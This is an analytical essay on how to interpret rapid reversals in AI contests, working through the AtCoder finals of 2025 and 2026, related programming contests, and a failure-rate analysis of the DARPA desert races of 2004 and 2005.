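# Rapid reversals in AI contests and what they show about AI progress

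## What an AI contest measures and what counts as a reversal

In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a yearly programming competition in Tokyo. In 2026 OpenAI's system won that division easily and won the algorithmic division the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

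Chess, video games and driverless vehicles have all had turnarounds like this, and people often use them to judge how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) is improving. That is sometimes fair, but the result alone doesn't show why a system lost one year and won the next. The system may have become much better, or only slightly better at the right moment. It is also possible that the rules changed, its developer spent more, or it was lucky.

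### Contests and benchmarks

A contest is an event held at a set time under published rules, in which AI systems compete with people, with each other or against a fixed task. A benchmark is a test that researchers use repeatedly to compare AI systems or track them over time. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides the standard benchmark into four parts: a problem to solve, a fixed dataset split into training and test portions, a scoring formula, and a public ranking. MNIST, one of the best-known benchmarks, asks systems to identify handwritten digits in small greyscale images. Current methods get about 99.87% of them right, so MNIST no longer shows which of two good systems is better.

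A contest organiser writes new questions, or lays out a new course, for each edition. This matters for today's language models because they train on large amounts of text from the internet. Once a test has been online for a while, its questions or answers may be in the training data, a problem known as contamination. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) defines an AI competition by its limited period, its objective scoring and its independent teams working in parallel. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, most of whom work for the competition platform Kaggle, argue in the paper that a benchmark cannot supply the fixed period, which lets every team meet the task while it is still new.

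Many contests also have human entrants, so nobody has to estimate how well people would have done. The organiser sets the conditions. For the 2026 match between people and OpenAI's agent, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) set a single problem over two days, with at least five minutes between submissions and no submissions overnight.

New problems make contest results harder to compare across years, though. Researchers can compare benchmark scores from different years directly. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. They can't compare two programming finals with different problems in the same way, because the later problems may have suited machines better or worse. Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, are sceptical of famous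 matches against human champions for related reasons. Usually only one system exists at that level, running it costs too much for thorough testing, and a result under one time limit may not hold under another.

A contest measures the combined performance of a program, its hardware, and the people who prepared both for it. Hernández-Orallo (2014) remarks in *AI Evaluation* that it was really the research team behind the chess computer Deep Blue, helped by a powerful machine, that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov.

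### Three kinds of result

- A match against an opponent: IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997.
- A task finished or not: no vehicle completed the desert race that the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2004, and five completed the race of 2005, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*.
- A score on an exam that people also sit: Google's system solved four of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score, as The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* recounts.

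A match score depends on the opponent as much as on the system. Chess players account for this with Elo ratings, which measure playing strength so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. Finishing a course does not depend on rivals in the same way, but a vehicle that stops a mile short is recorded as not finishing, just like one that never started. Exam marks show partial progress, although medals hide some of it because a single mark can separate silver from gold. Some contests mix these forms. In AtCoder's heuristic division, each program earns points on an open-ended task, and the organisers then rank the entrants. The points are better evidence than the rank, which is the headline result.

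### How contests became yardsticks

Researchers turned to chess early. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1949 that computer chess had no practical importance but might serve as "a wedge in attacking other problems". Two years later, Alan Turing published a program, worked out on paper, that could play a complete game. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, describes both episodes in *Historic trends in chess AI*. Chess was a convenient yardstick because its rules leave no doubt about who won, and many people took skill at it for a sign of general intelligence.

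In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a significant part of an artificial visual system over one summer. AI researchers of the period made many such promises and did not keep them. After funding cuts, DARPA, which paid for AI research, needed a way to tell whether the field was advancing. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it responded in the late 1980s with the Common Task Framework, which gave entrants a concrete problem and public data for building a system, then scored the system on data they had not seen. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits this approach mainly to Fred Jelinek of IBM and Charles Wayne of DARPA, and says it was tested in speech recognition and machine translation.

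Annual events followed in the 1990s, including the Text Retrieval Conference for search systems and RoboCup for football-playing robots. Escalante and Kruchinina (2023), in *Academic Competitions*, count the ImageNet challenge, which ran from 2010 to 2017, among the most successful contests in computer vision. It was also a benchmark, since teams competed every year on the same kind of labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat the other entries by about 11 percentage points, and the field's methods changed afterwards.

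Government prizes are much older. In 1714 the British crown offered a reward for a method of finding longitude to within half a degree. In 2003, after reviewing a National Academy of Engineering report on prize competitions, DARPA decided to use a prize authority from Congress to speed up work on driverless ground vehicles. Nobody won the $1 million prize in 2004, but DARPA (2004) told Congress that the event had been a success. That is reasonable if the aim was to draw people into the work rather than to measure it. It is also a reason for caution, because a prize draws effort toward one task, and progress on that task may be faster than on tasks without prizes.

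AI companies now enter olympiads for school students. In mathematics, Google scored at silver level in 2024, Google and OpenAI scored at gold level in 2025, and the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks in 2026. The questions are new and very hard, and even people who have never heard of a benchmark understand what a gold medal means.

### What counts as a reversal

A reversal is a loss or failure in one edition of a contest followed by a clear win or success within about two years. OpenAI's system for Dota 2, a video game between teams of five, is a fairly clean example because the same developer lost and then won in under a year. The system lost to professional players at the game's biggest event of 2018 and beat OG, the world champion team, in April 2019. A clear win does not rule out weaknesses that a patient opponent can find. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge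 and colleagues, 2019) reports that over four days of public play after that victory, the system won 99.4% of its competitive games, yet one human team beat it ten times in a row.

Narrow losses are harder to classify. In the early 1990s, IBM's backgammon program TD-Gammon lost a 40-game series to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. If it had won a rematch by a point, the record would have shown a reversal with almost no change in skill. OpenAI's 2025 model also lost narrowly, finishing second after leading for most of the ten hours. Its successor's win in 2026 still counts as a reversal because the margin was wide, but the 2025 model was already close to winning. In the algorithmic division, OpenAI's models were not good enough to compete in 2025, so strictly there was no loss to reverse, even though the gain in ability may have been larger there than in the other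 division.

Hardly any reversal involves exactly the same system twice, so a successor from the same developer counts. IBM, for example, heavily upgraded Deep Blue between its 4–2 loss to Kasparov in 1996 and the rematch. A reversal is harder to interpret when the developer changes. AI systems had competed in yearly StarCraft contests since 2009, and people still had a clear advantage in that strategy game when Google DeepMind, a newcomer to the game, unveiled AlphaStar, which beat two professionals. Such a case is evidence about the best AI in the world at each date, but it is poor evidence about how fast any one team improved, and the newcomer may already have had much of the necessary skill, untested, when the others were losing.

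Results from different events are even harder to compare. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, entered an agent in a four-hour AtCoder contest and finished ahead of 804 people. The win was impressive, but it did not reverse OpenAI's loss in the 2025 final, because the field and the problem were different.

The time between results also matters. A draughts program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and in 1994 the program Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player in the game's history. Those results are 42 years apart, which is too long to count as a rapid reversal. The two-year limit is a convention, and a reversal that takes two and a half years is not fundamentally different from one that takes two. But the longer the gap, the more easily steady improvement can explain the result.

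### Range, thresholds, conditions and carry-over

How much improvement a reversal represents depends on where it falls in the human range, which runs from an untrained beginner to the best person in the world. In chess, that range runs from an Elo rating of about 800 to 2882, the highest on record for a person. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that computers took about 49 years to cross it, from 1957 to 2006. AI Impacts (2020) puts the crossing time at over thirty years for draughts and about twenty for StarCraft, but at only three for going from untrained to trained human level in classifying ImageNet photographs.

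Some writers expect AI to cross the human range quickly in general, because human brains are so alike. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives a reason to doubt this, which is that AI took decades to cross the range in board games, though it notes that board games may be unusual. Either way, a system that loses to a champion and then beats one was near the top of the human range on both dates, so the contest recorded only the last short part of its progress across that range.

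A threshold effect occurs when a gradual change in ability looks sudden because the result is recorded only as win or loss, finish or failure. For example, a hypothetical chess program that gains 60 rating points a year might trail the champion by 30 points at their first match and lead by 30 at a rematch a year later. Under the usual Elo formula, its expected share of the match points rises from about 46% to about 54%, a modest increase that makes it the favorite.

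The real record of computer chess is close to this picture. AI Impacts examined the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years and came partly from new hardware. Deep Blue's victory came in the middle of this fairly smooth climb and did not establish that the machine was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts estimates that the top machine rating passed the top human rating only in 2006, though the comparison is rough because the machine ratings come from games between programs.

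Conditions are everything besides the system's ability that can change a result, such as rules, course, time limit, hardware and outside help. Canaan and colleagues list what can differ between a person and a machine: the information each receives, the actions each can take, practice, stored knowledge, computing power, fatigue and nerves, and common sense. For example, OpenAI's Dota 2 system could read the health of every visible unit at once, while a person had to click on the units one at a time. Canaan and colleagues conclude that no match can be completely fair unless the machine is practically a human being. Judging a reversal often doesn't require a completely fair match. It depends most on which conditions changed between the two editions, because an advantage the machine had in both may help explain why it won but cannot by itself explain why it lost the year before.

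Carry-over is the extent to which success in a contest predicts success at other work. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the same issue as "extrapolation inference", which means inferring scores on related tests from a score on one. The inference is sound only if performance holds up when the problems, the data or the scoring change. People make it almost without noticing when they watch a human expert. For example, they would expect the world's best Go player to cope with a board of another size. But AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, belonged to a line of systems that could not adapt to such variations without further training.

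### The questions in order

Nine questions help distinguish a large gain in ability from other explanations. Asking them in order saves work, because if luck could explain both results, there is no speed of progress to calculate.

1. What happened? The organiser's rules and standings come before anyone's announcement.
2. On what scale? A win or a finish has to become a number, such as a rating or a failure rate, meaning the average number of failures per mile or per other unit of work.
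3. Could it be luck? Six games of chess are a small sample.
4. Did the contest change? A shorter course or a looser time limit can produce a reversal with no gain in ability.
5. What was spent? The bill includes computing power during training and also test-time compute, the computing power a system uses while answering.
6. Who set and graded the questions? Contamination and lenient marking both raise scores.
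7. How fast was the progress? The answer needs results from before the loss and after the win, compared with the earlier trend.
8. How typical is the case? People remember turnarounds and forget the contests that machines went on losing.
9. Does the win carry over? A system can lead the world at a contest and still be of little use at the job that the contest resembles.

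## Establishing what happened at the AtCoder finals of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI lost at the AtCoder finals in 2025 and won twice in 2026. The reversal is real, but it is easy to misjudge from those results alone. AtCoder holds two competitions at its finals and invites twelve people to each. OpenAI's systems entered one in 2025 and both in 2026, and AtCoder lengthened both competitions between those years.

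### How the two divisions keep score

Entrants in the heuristic division all get the same optimisation problem, which is too large for anyone to find the best possible answer in the time allowed. They write programs that look for good answers, and AtCoder scores each program on the quality of its answers for a set of inputs. Entrants can resubmit during the contest and watch a provisional ranking change. After the contest closes, AtCoder runs each entrant's last working submission on a larger set of new inputs, as AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) explains. A program that suits only the earlier inputs can therefore fall in the final ranking. The 2026 rules kept this procedure.

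The algorithm division sets five problems with exact answers. A correct program earns all the points for its problem and an incorrect one earns nothing. Entrants with equal points are ranked by how soon they reached that score, with five minutes added for each wrong attempt, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026).

A heuristic score can reflect very small improvements, but its unit is specific to one problem, so scores can't be compared across contests. Algorithm scores are easier to understand, but they rise in large steps and stop at a fixed maximum, so they can't show how much harder a problem the winner could have solved.

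### 2025: second place out of thirteen

On 16 July 2025, the heuristic finalists worked from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. on a problem called "Group Commands and Wall Planning". The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that OpenAI's system ran without human help for the full ten hours. The system started strongly, briefly lost the lead, regained it, and fell behind Przemysław Dębiak for good only near the end.

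Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reported that Dębiak finished with 1,812,272,558,909 points and the system with 1,654,675,725,406. Dębiak's score was 9.5% higher, but that margin doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in skill. A gap of that size may separate first place from second on one heuristic problem and first from tenth on another.

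Reports differ on how many people the system beat. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) puts it ahead of ten other finalists in a field of twelve. Understanding AI counts eleven human finalists besides Dębiak, which makes thirteen entrants including the system. The second count fits AtCoder's practice of inviting twelve people. The discrepancy may have arisen because AtCoder published standings both with and without OpenAI's system. The Japanese programmer terry_u16 calls himself the 2025 runner-up in his profile in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026), which is correct for the human standings, but he came third when the system is included.

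In the year it lost, the system outscored eleven of the twelve people AtCoder had invited as the world's best at this kind of problem. It would have won with a tenth more points on that day's problem.

OpenAI did not reveal which model it had used, although heise online describes it as comparable to o3, the company's main reasoning model at the time. The site also says that all entrants worked on identical hardware from AtCoder. This probably refers to the machines that ran everyone's submitted programs, not the computers running the model, since a model of that kind needs data-centre hardware.

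### 2026: two wide margins

According to Understanding AI, the organisers chose a heuristic problem for 2026 that was meant to favour human entrants. An Hye-min (안혜민) describes the task in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, an article for the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Entrants placed mirrors, splitters and absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid to produce beams of light of a required brightness. They were given 100 random targets, such as 0.214 or 0.731, and could make at most 200 changes to the parts. With an average of only two changes per target, they could not rebuild the layout each time, so a good program had to find one layout that could produce many brightness levels with small adjustments.

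According to An Hye-min, OpenAI's system finished close to the maximum of 50 billion points, with about seven times the score of the best person. A year earlier, its score had been 91% of the best person's. This change doesn't show that the system became seven or eight times better, because the two problems used different scoring formulas, and under some formulas a modest improvement in design multiplies the score.

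Dębiak told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days of work to match the machine's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. His estimate is more useful because days of human work, unlike points, mean roughly the same thing in any contest. But it is one expert's guess, and nobody has tested it.

An Hye-min reports that a person briefly overtook the system on the second day, which the final gap does not show. If the contest had stopped then, and the final tests had confirmed the ranking, people would have won for the second year running. The system must have earned most of its winning score after that. The two-day format therefore had a large effect on the margin, and possibly on the result. The ban on overnight submissions did not stop anyone from working, so the system could have continued while the human contestants slept.

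The human field had also changed. Dębiak is not on AtCoder's list of the twelve heuristic finalists for 2026, so the system never had a rematch with the person who had beaten it. Terry_u16 did return, along with others from the year before. Dębiak's absence probably made no difference to who won, given how wide the gap was and that he himself was thinking in terms of days, though it would have mattered a great deal if the system had won by 5%.

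The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reported that the system solved all five problems in the algorithm division for 8,300 points, while the human runner-up, under the name tour1st, scored 4,300. According to AtCoder's published point values, problems A and B were worth 900 points each, C was worth 1,500, and D and E were worth 2,500 each, so 8,300 was the highest possible score. No person solved C or E, so the runner-up must have solved A, B and D.

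The solving times give a better idea of how hard the problems were. The Chinese programmer jiangly solved problem A before the system did. After two hours, the system had failed several times at D and E, and no person had solved more than one problem. The system solved D after about three hours. E took it nearly six hours and five wrong attempts, according to An Hye-min.

The longer time limit widened the system's win in this division but did not decide it. The 2026 final lasted 420 minutes (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*, 2026), up from 300 the year before (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm*, 2025). Under the old limit, the system would have run out of time on E and finished with 5,800 points. It would still have won, even if the runner-up had kept all 4,300 of his points.

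Borys Minaiev, a former world champion at student programming who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system during the broadcast. He said it was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, inside a small program that let it use more computing power while answering. It had no internet access. The team expected a full score because the system had usually solved everything in under an hour on earlier contests, but problems D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem they had seen. Minaiev said the team's systems could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

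Outsiders could not run that exact system, so later results from other developers are useful support. Ginsburg (2026) reports in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that in the same summer, an Nvidia system outscored the best human contestant at the 2026 informatics olympiad for school students.

NetEase's (网易) *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes an informal test in November that gave three publicly available models a five-day-old problem from the contest site Codeforces. Only one of 519 human entrants had solved it, almost 110 minutes into a two-hour round. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15 and a half. Both programs gave the right answer on 10,000 small test cases, but the testers checked them on their own computers and did not submit them to the site's judge. Claude Opus 5.5,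 whose tools the testers had switched off, returned only a command for checking its own guess. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because each had one problem to solve and the people had seven. Even so, the test suggests that by late 2026 this level of skill did not depend on one company's special entry.

### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

Before the first final, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) had already described the company's progress from o1 to early versions of o3. It also covered o1-ioi, a version with hand-designed contest strategies. In July, a model comparable to o3 took second place in Tokyo. After his win, Dębiak said that humanity had prevailed "for now".

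Stronger evidence came in September 2025 from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a yearly event for university teams of three. At the finals in Baku, 139 teams had five hours to solve twelve problems. The final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025) shows that the winners, from St. Petersburg State University, solved eleven, the last with two minutes left. OpenAI's system solved all twelve, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). GPT-5, which was already publicly available, produced eleven of the correct answers, and an experimental model solved the remaining problem in nine submissions.

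Google entered a version of its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model, which solved ten problems in a total time of 677 minutes. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, say that this would have placed it second among the university teams. The scoreboard supports this claim, since the University of Tokyo came second with ten problems and a total time of 1,116 minutes. Gemini also solved problem C, which no university team solved.

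Neither company's system was an official entrant. OpenAI says it sent its programs to an official ICPC judge during the contest. Google's system competed remotely and started ten minutes after the students. Lin and Cheng note that ICPC confirmed the submitted solutions but did not examine the system or the process behind them. The correctness of the answers is therefore well established, but outsiders have only the companies' accounts of how the systems produced them.

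Sakana AI's agent, ALE-Agent, won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 against 804 people on 14 December 2025. Contestants had four hours to plan production in a factory where some machines make apples and others make more machines. Sakana AI says that the agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, then took the lead with its first submission. It competed closely with the programmer yosupo before taking the lead for good about two and a half hours into the contest. The agent called two models from other companies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, more than 4,700 times in total.

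Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models and was stunned by the result. He judged from the logs that people were still better at the careful reasoning needed for the first stage of a solution. The agent's advantage was that it could try an enormous number of variations.

Despite this win, ALE-Agent's overall record was still weaker than that of the best people. Its places in earlier contests ranged from 8th to 53rd, according to CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026). Sakana AI calculated its rating as 2592, which would rank 66th among active users. The twelve people in the 2026 heuristic final had ratings between 2904 and 3332. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, also said that the agent had tended to do best in short events, and the final would last two days.

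The 804 people may also have been at a disadvantage. AtCoder's rules dated June 2025 forbid some uses of generative AI in its ordinary heuristic contests, while ALE-Agent took part by special permission. The result therefore compares an AI system with people who could not make full use of AI. That is a fair contest, but a poor guide to what a programmer with good tools could have done.

By the end of 2025, it was reasonable to forecast that an AI system would win the heuristic division. The system would have needed only 9.5% more points to win in July, and a different developer's agent had since won a large open contest. Nobody could have predicted the size of the margin from those results.

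The algorithm division was harder to predict. A perfect score in Baku showed that AI systems could beat the best student teams, but AtCoder's problems are harder. Minaiev's remark about the previous six months implies that even after Baku, OpenAI's systems were some way from solving AtCoder's 2026 set. If he is right, an outsider who predicted a clean sweep from the ICPC result would have been relying on progress that had not happened yet.

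The finalists seem to have taken the threat seriously. When yosupo was asked before the 2026 final which programmers he respected, he said he had added ChatGPT Pro to the list.

The next ICPC finals would have provided another comparison, but they have not taken place. Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates as 15 to 20 November 2026, and a July draft of ICPC's *Schedule of Events* (2026) still listed the contest for 19 November. ICPC has since moved the finals to 4–9 April 2027, so there are no AI or human results from November 2026 to cite.

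### What to record for a pair of contests

Knowing each contest's system, human entrants, rules, score, margin and source is enough to prevent most misreadings. The record below gives these facts for OpenAI's three appearances at the AtCoder finals.

| | Heuristic 2025 | Heuristic 2026 | Algorithm 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Unnamed model, comparable to o3 | Comparable to GPT-5.6 | Comparable to GPT-5.6, with extra computing power while answering |
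| Human entrants | Twelve, including Dębiak | Twelve, without Dębiak | Twelve |
| Rules | One problem, 10 hours | One problem, two days | Five problems, 7 hours |
| Score, AI to best person | 1.65 trillion to 1.81 trillion | Near 50 billion to about a seventh of that | 8,300 to 4,300 |
| Margin | Lost by 9.5% | Won by at least a few days of human work (Dębiak's guess) | Won by five problems to three |
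| Source for the scores | Government Technology | An Hye-min | The Decoder |

The most common error is to judge the size of a performance gap by rank alone. Second place in 2025 and first place in 2026 are only one rank apart, but the margin was narrow in 2025 and enormous in 2026. A large change in rank can also exaggerate progress. ALE-Agent rose from 8th or lower to 1st, but its rating was still far below those of the finalists. Reporting the score beside each rank, along with the maximum possible score if there is one, prevents this error.

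It is also risky to rely on an announcement from a company with a stake in the result. OpenAI sponsored the finals in both years. AtCoder set the problems and ran the programs, so the sponsorship is no reason to doubt the scores. But most of what is known about the system, such as its autonomy, lack of internet access and underlying model, comes from OpenAI. The source entry should therefore separate what AtCoder checked from what OpenAI said.

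Provisional results are a particular problem in heuristic contests because the final tests can change the order when the margin is narrow. Dębiak announced his victory right after the 2025 contest ended, before AtCoder had run those tests.

Copying errors are frequent even in sources close to the event. Sakana AI's account of its own win places the 2025 final in August, but AtCoder's page dates it to 16 July. Only five months separated that final from Sakana AI's win, so a wrong month would distort any calculation of speed. CNews says that the agent's calls to other companies' models cost about $1,300, but Sakana AI gives that as the total bill. About $1,000 of it was for the models and the rest was for infrastructure such as rented servers.

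## Turning finish or failure into a rate in the desert races of 2004 and 2005

Each rank at the AtCoder finals was based on a score. The headline result of the desert races was cruder, with no finishers in 2004 and five in 2005, but DARPA also published how far each vehicle went. We can estimate a failure rate from those distances.

### Two races, 19 months apart

The race on 13 March 2004 covered 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself over the route fastest, provided it finished in under ten hours. Fifteen teams qualified. DARPA (2006) wrote that all 15 attempted the route, but the results in DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) list two that withdrew before the start. One of these had built a self-balancing motorcycle, which appeared at the starting line only for a remote-control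 demonstration and immediately fell over, according to Popular Science's *DARPA's Debacle in the Desert* (2004).

Four of the 13 vehicles that tried never left the start area, and five more stopped within a mile and a half. One flipped at its first right-angle turn, one got tangled in wire, and the truck TerraMax kept backing away from bushes. The remaining four stopped between miles 5.2 and 7.4. Sandstorm, a converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, went the farthest.

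DARPA doubled the prize for the race of 8 October 2005, which covered 132 miles and started and ended in Primm. Of the 23 vehicles that set off, five finished. Stanley, a Volkswagen that a Stanford University team had converted, won in just under 6 hours and 54 minutes. Sandstorm came second, about 11 minutes slower, followed by the Red Team's other vehicle, H1ghlander, and the Gray Team's entry from Louisiana. TerraMax had covered about 80 miles by sunset, so DARPA paused it overnight and let it finish the next morning. It averaged 10.2 mph and took almost 13 hours of driving, so only four of the five finishers met the time limit. The best of the other 18 vehicles stopped at mile 81.

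### How a finish line creates a threshold effect

Suppose a vehicle fails once every 60 miles on average, and every mile is equally dangerous. Its chance of getting through any one mile is then about 59/60. To finish the 132-mile course of 2005, it must do this 132 times in a row, which has a probability of (59/60)^132, or about 11%. In general, the chance of finishing a course of D miles is exp(−D/m), where m is the average number of miles between failures and exp is the exponential function.

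The best vehicle of 2004 covered a little over seven miles. If m is 7.3, the chance of finishing 142 miles is exp(−142/7.3), or about 4 in a billion. The same formula gives these results for the 2005 course:

| Average miles between failures | Chance of finishing 132 miles | Expected finishers among 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 2 in 100 million | Practically none |
| 15 | 0.015% | 0.003 |
| 30 | 1.2% | 0.3 |
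| 60 | 11% | 2.5 |
| 120 | 33% | 7.7 |
| 240 | 58% | 13.3 |

The distance between failures doubles with each row. A field that improved from 7.5 miles to 30 would be four times as reliable, yet there would still be about a 75% chance that nobody finished. Another fourfold gain, from 30 miles to 120, would produce seven or eight finishers. Because of this threshold effect, someone who counted only finishers would conclude that nothing happened during the first gain and that a breakthrough happened during the second, even though reliability improved by the same factor both times.

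### From distances to a failure rate

The usual estimate of m is the total distance driven by all vehicles divided by the number of failures. Finishers add miles but no failures, since the race ended before they broke down.

In 2005 the five finishers drove a total of 660 miles and the other 18 vehicles drove 452, according to DARPA's table. With 18 failures in 1,112 miles, m was about 62 miles. In 2004 the 13 vehicles drove a total of 29.2 miles and all failed, so m was about 2.2 miles. The figure of 7.3 used above was high because it came from the best vehicle in the field.

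By this measure the failure rate fell by a factor of about 27 in 19 months. If the improvement was steady, the distance between failures doubled every four months. That is very fast, but the jump from no finishers to five makes the improvement look as if the vehicles had gone from being unable to drive to being able to.

The distances are also much stronger evidence of improvement than the finishes. If each of the 13 vehicles in 2004 had matched the later field's 5-in-23 chance of finishing, all 13 would still have failed about 4% of the time, so bad luck could conceivably explain the whole reversal. But if those vehicles had averaged 62 miles between failures, the chance that none would get past mile 7.4 would have been less than one in a trillion.

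Returning teams also improved. Eleven teams raced in both years, and all of them went farther in 2005. The Golem Group went from 5.2 miles to 22. Team ENSCO, whose vehicle had flipped after a fifth of a mile in 2004, reached mile 81. The median distance for the eleven teams rose from 1.2 miles to 26, counting only the better vehicle where a team had two.

### Why five vehicles finished

With m at 62 miles, each vehicle in the 2005 race had a 12% chance of finishing, and the expected number of finishers was 2.7. Five finished, but five or more would finish by chance about one time in eight. We can learn more from where the vehicles stopped.

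| Result in 2005 | Expected if every vehicle had m = 62 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped in the first 30 miles | 8.8 | 14 |
| Stopped between miles 30 and 81 | 8.0 | 4 |
| Stopped after mile 81 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Finished | 2.7 | 5 |

Vehicles failed more often early on, and less often later, than a constant failure rate would predict. The field averaged one failure every 35 miles driven over the first 30 miles of the course, and one every 155 after that. The rate fell because the unreliable vehicles dropped out and the reliable ones drove most of the later miles, not because the vehicles got better as they drove.

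In a hypothetical field, seven vehicles average 300 miles between failures and sixteen average 25. Pooling their results would give an m of about 62, the same as the real field, but the expected number of finishers would be 4.6, almost all of them from the seven more reliable vehicles. The results of the two teams that entered two vehicles each fit this explanation. Both of the Red Team's vehicles finished, while Virginia Tech's stopped at miles 39 and 44.

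So the average for a field is a poor guide to whether anyone will finish, which depends on the best few entrants. Much better data exist for one of them, the Stanford team. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) report in *Stanley* that the team mainly measured progress by the average distance between failures that forced a human driver to take over. This distance rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. The team's car, Stanley, then drove its last 418 miles before the qualifying event without such a failure, including a single run of 200 miles.

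At 20 miles between failures, Stanley's chance of finishing would have been about 1 in 700. Three months before it won, a forecaster who had the team's private figures and assumed no further progress would have expected it to fail. The 418 clean miles make a low new value of m unlikely, though they don't determine it exactly. If m had been only 139 miles, the chance of a clean run that long would have been 1 in 20, and even then Stanley would have had a 39% chance of finishing. If m was 418, the chance was 73%. Most of the improvement in Stanley's chances therefore came during a few months of testing.

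Sandstorm's 2004 run allows a rough comparison. Urmson (2004) lists six incidents in its 7.4 miles: it hit three fence posts and a boulder, stopped once for about five seconds, and finally got stuck on the edge of a hairpin bend. A safety driver would presumably have stepped in for all but the brief stop, which makes one serious failure every mile and a half, close to Stanley's figure nine months later. On this evidence, the Stanford team was not ahead of the 2004 leader at the end of that year.

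### Where the hard miles lay

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that every mile is equally dangerous, which was plainly false in 2004. The four best vehicles each drove the first five miles, 20 vehicle-miles in all, without a race-ending failure. Then all four stopped within the next two and a half miles, on the route over Daggett Ridge. One lacked the throttle to climb a steep hill, and another ran into an embankment. Officials paused a third to let a tow truck through, and a football-sized rock then kept it from moving again. The fourth, Sandstorm, got the farthest, reaching the switchbacks.

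The 2005 route began on a dry lake bed. Stanley reached its top speed, 38 mph, before mile 6, and its average speed peaked at mile 7, about where Sandstorm got stuck in 2004. The most difficult section, a steep and narrow descent through Beer Bottle Pass with a sheer drop on one side, came near the end. According to a reader's comment under Techdirt's *Grand Challenge Seems A Lot More Grand This Year* (2005), which cites an interview on the race's website, the hardest part came 7 miles into the first course and 125 miles into the second. This is hearsay, but it fits DARPA's descriptions of both routes.

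DARPA called it a significant accomplishment that all but one of the 2005 vehicles beat the best distance of 2004. This is weaker evidence of progress than it sounds, because the first seven miles were much easier in 2005. For the same reason, the estimate of 62 miles overstates the ability of the 2005 field, and the estimate of 2.2 miles understates that of the 2004 field.

The number of finishers is less sensitive to this problem. If the failure rate varies along a route, the chance of finishing depends on the total danger, not on the order of the dangers. Moving a mountain pass from mile 7 to mile 125 lets the vehicles that fail travel farther, but every finisher still has to cross it. With the pass at the end, the 2004 vehicles might have covered 20 or 30 miles and looked far more promising, but they would almost certainly still have failed to finish.

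Comparing only the first five miles of each race reduces the effect of the mountains. In 2004, vehicles drove a combined 24 miles or so within that stretch, and nine of them failed. In 2005, they drove 111 miles and one failed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the 2004 course had narrow gates where the 2005 course had open lake bed, and one failure is too few for a precise rate. But four of the nine failures in 2004 had nothing to do with terrain. They happened in the start area, where one vehicle's brakes locked and another circled the wrong way.

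The 2005 course was ten miles shorter than the 2004 course, but that made little difference. At an average of 62 miles between failures, ten more miles would lower the chance of finishing from 12% to 10%. The 2005 course was still demanding: DARPA counted more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees, and RoadTrip America mentions nine cattle-guard crossings, three tunnels and deep sand. Neither of DARPA's reports gives matching counts for 2004, so we can't compare the courses feature by feature to tell whether the 2005 course was easier overall.

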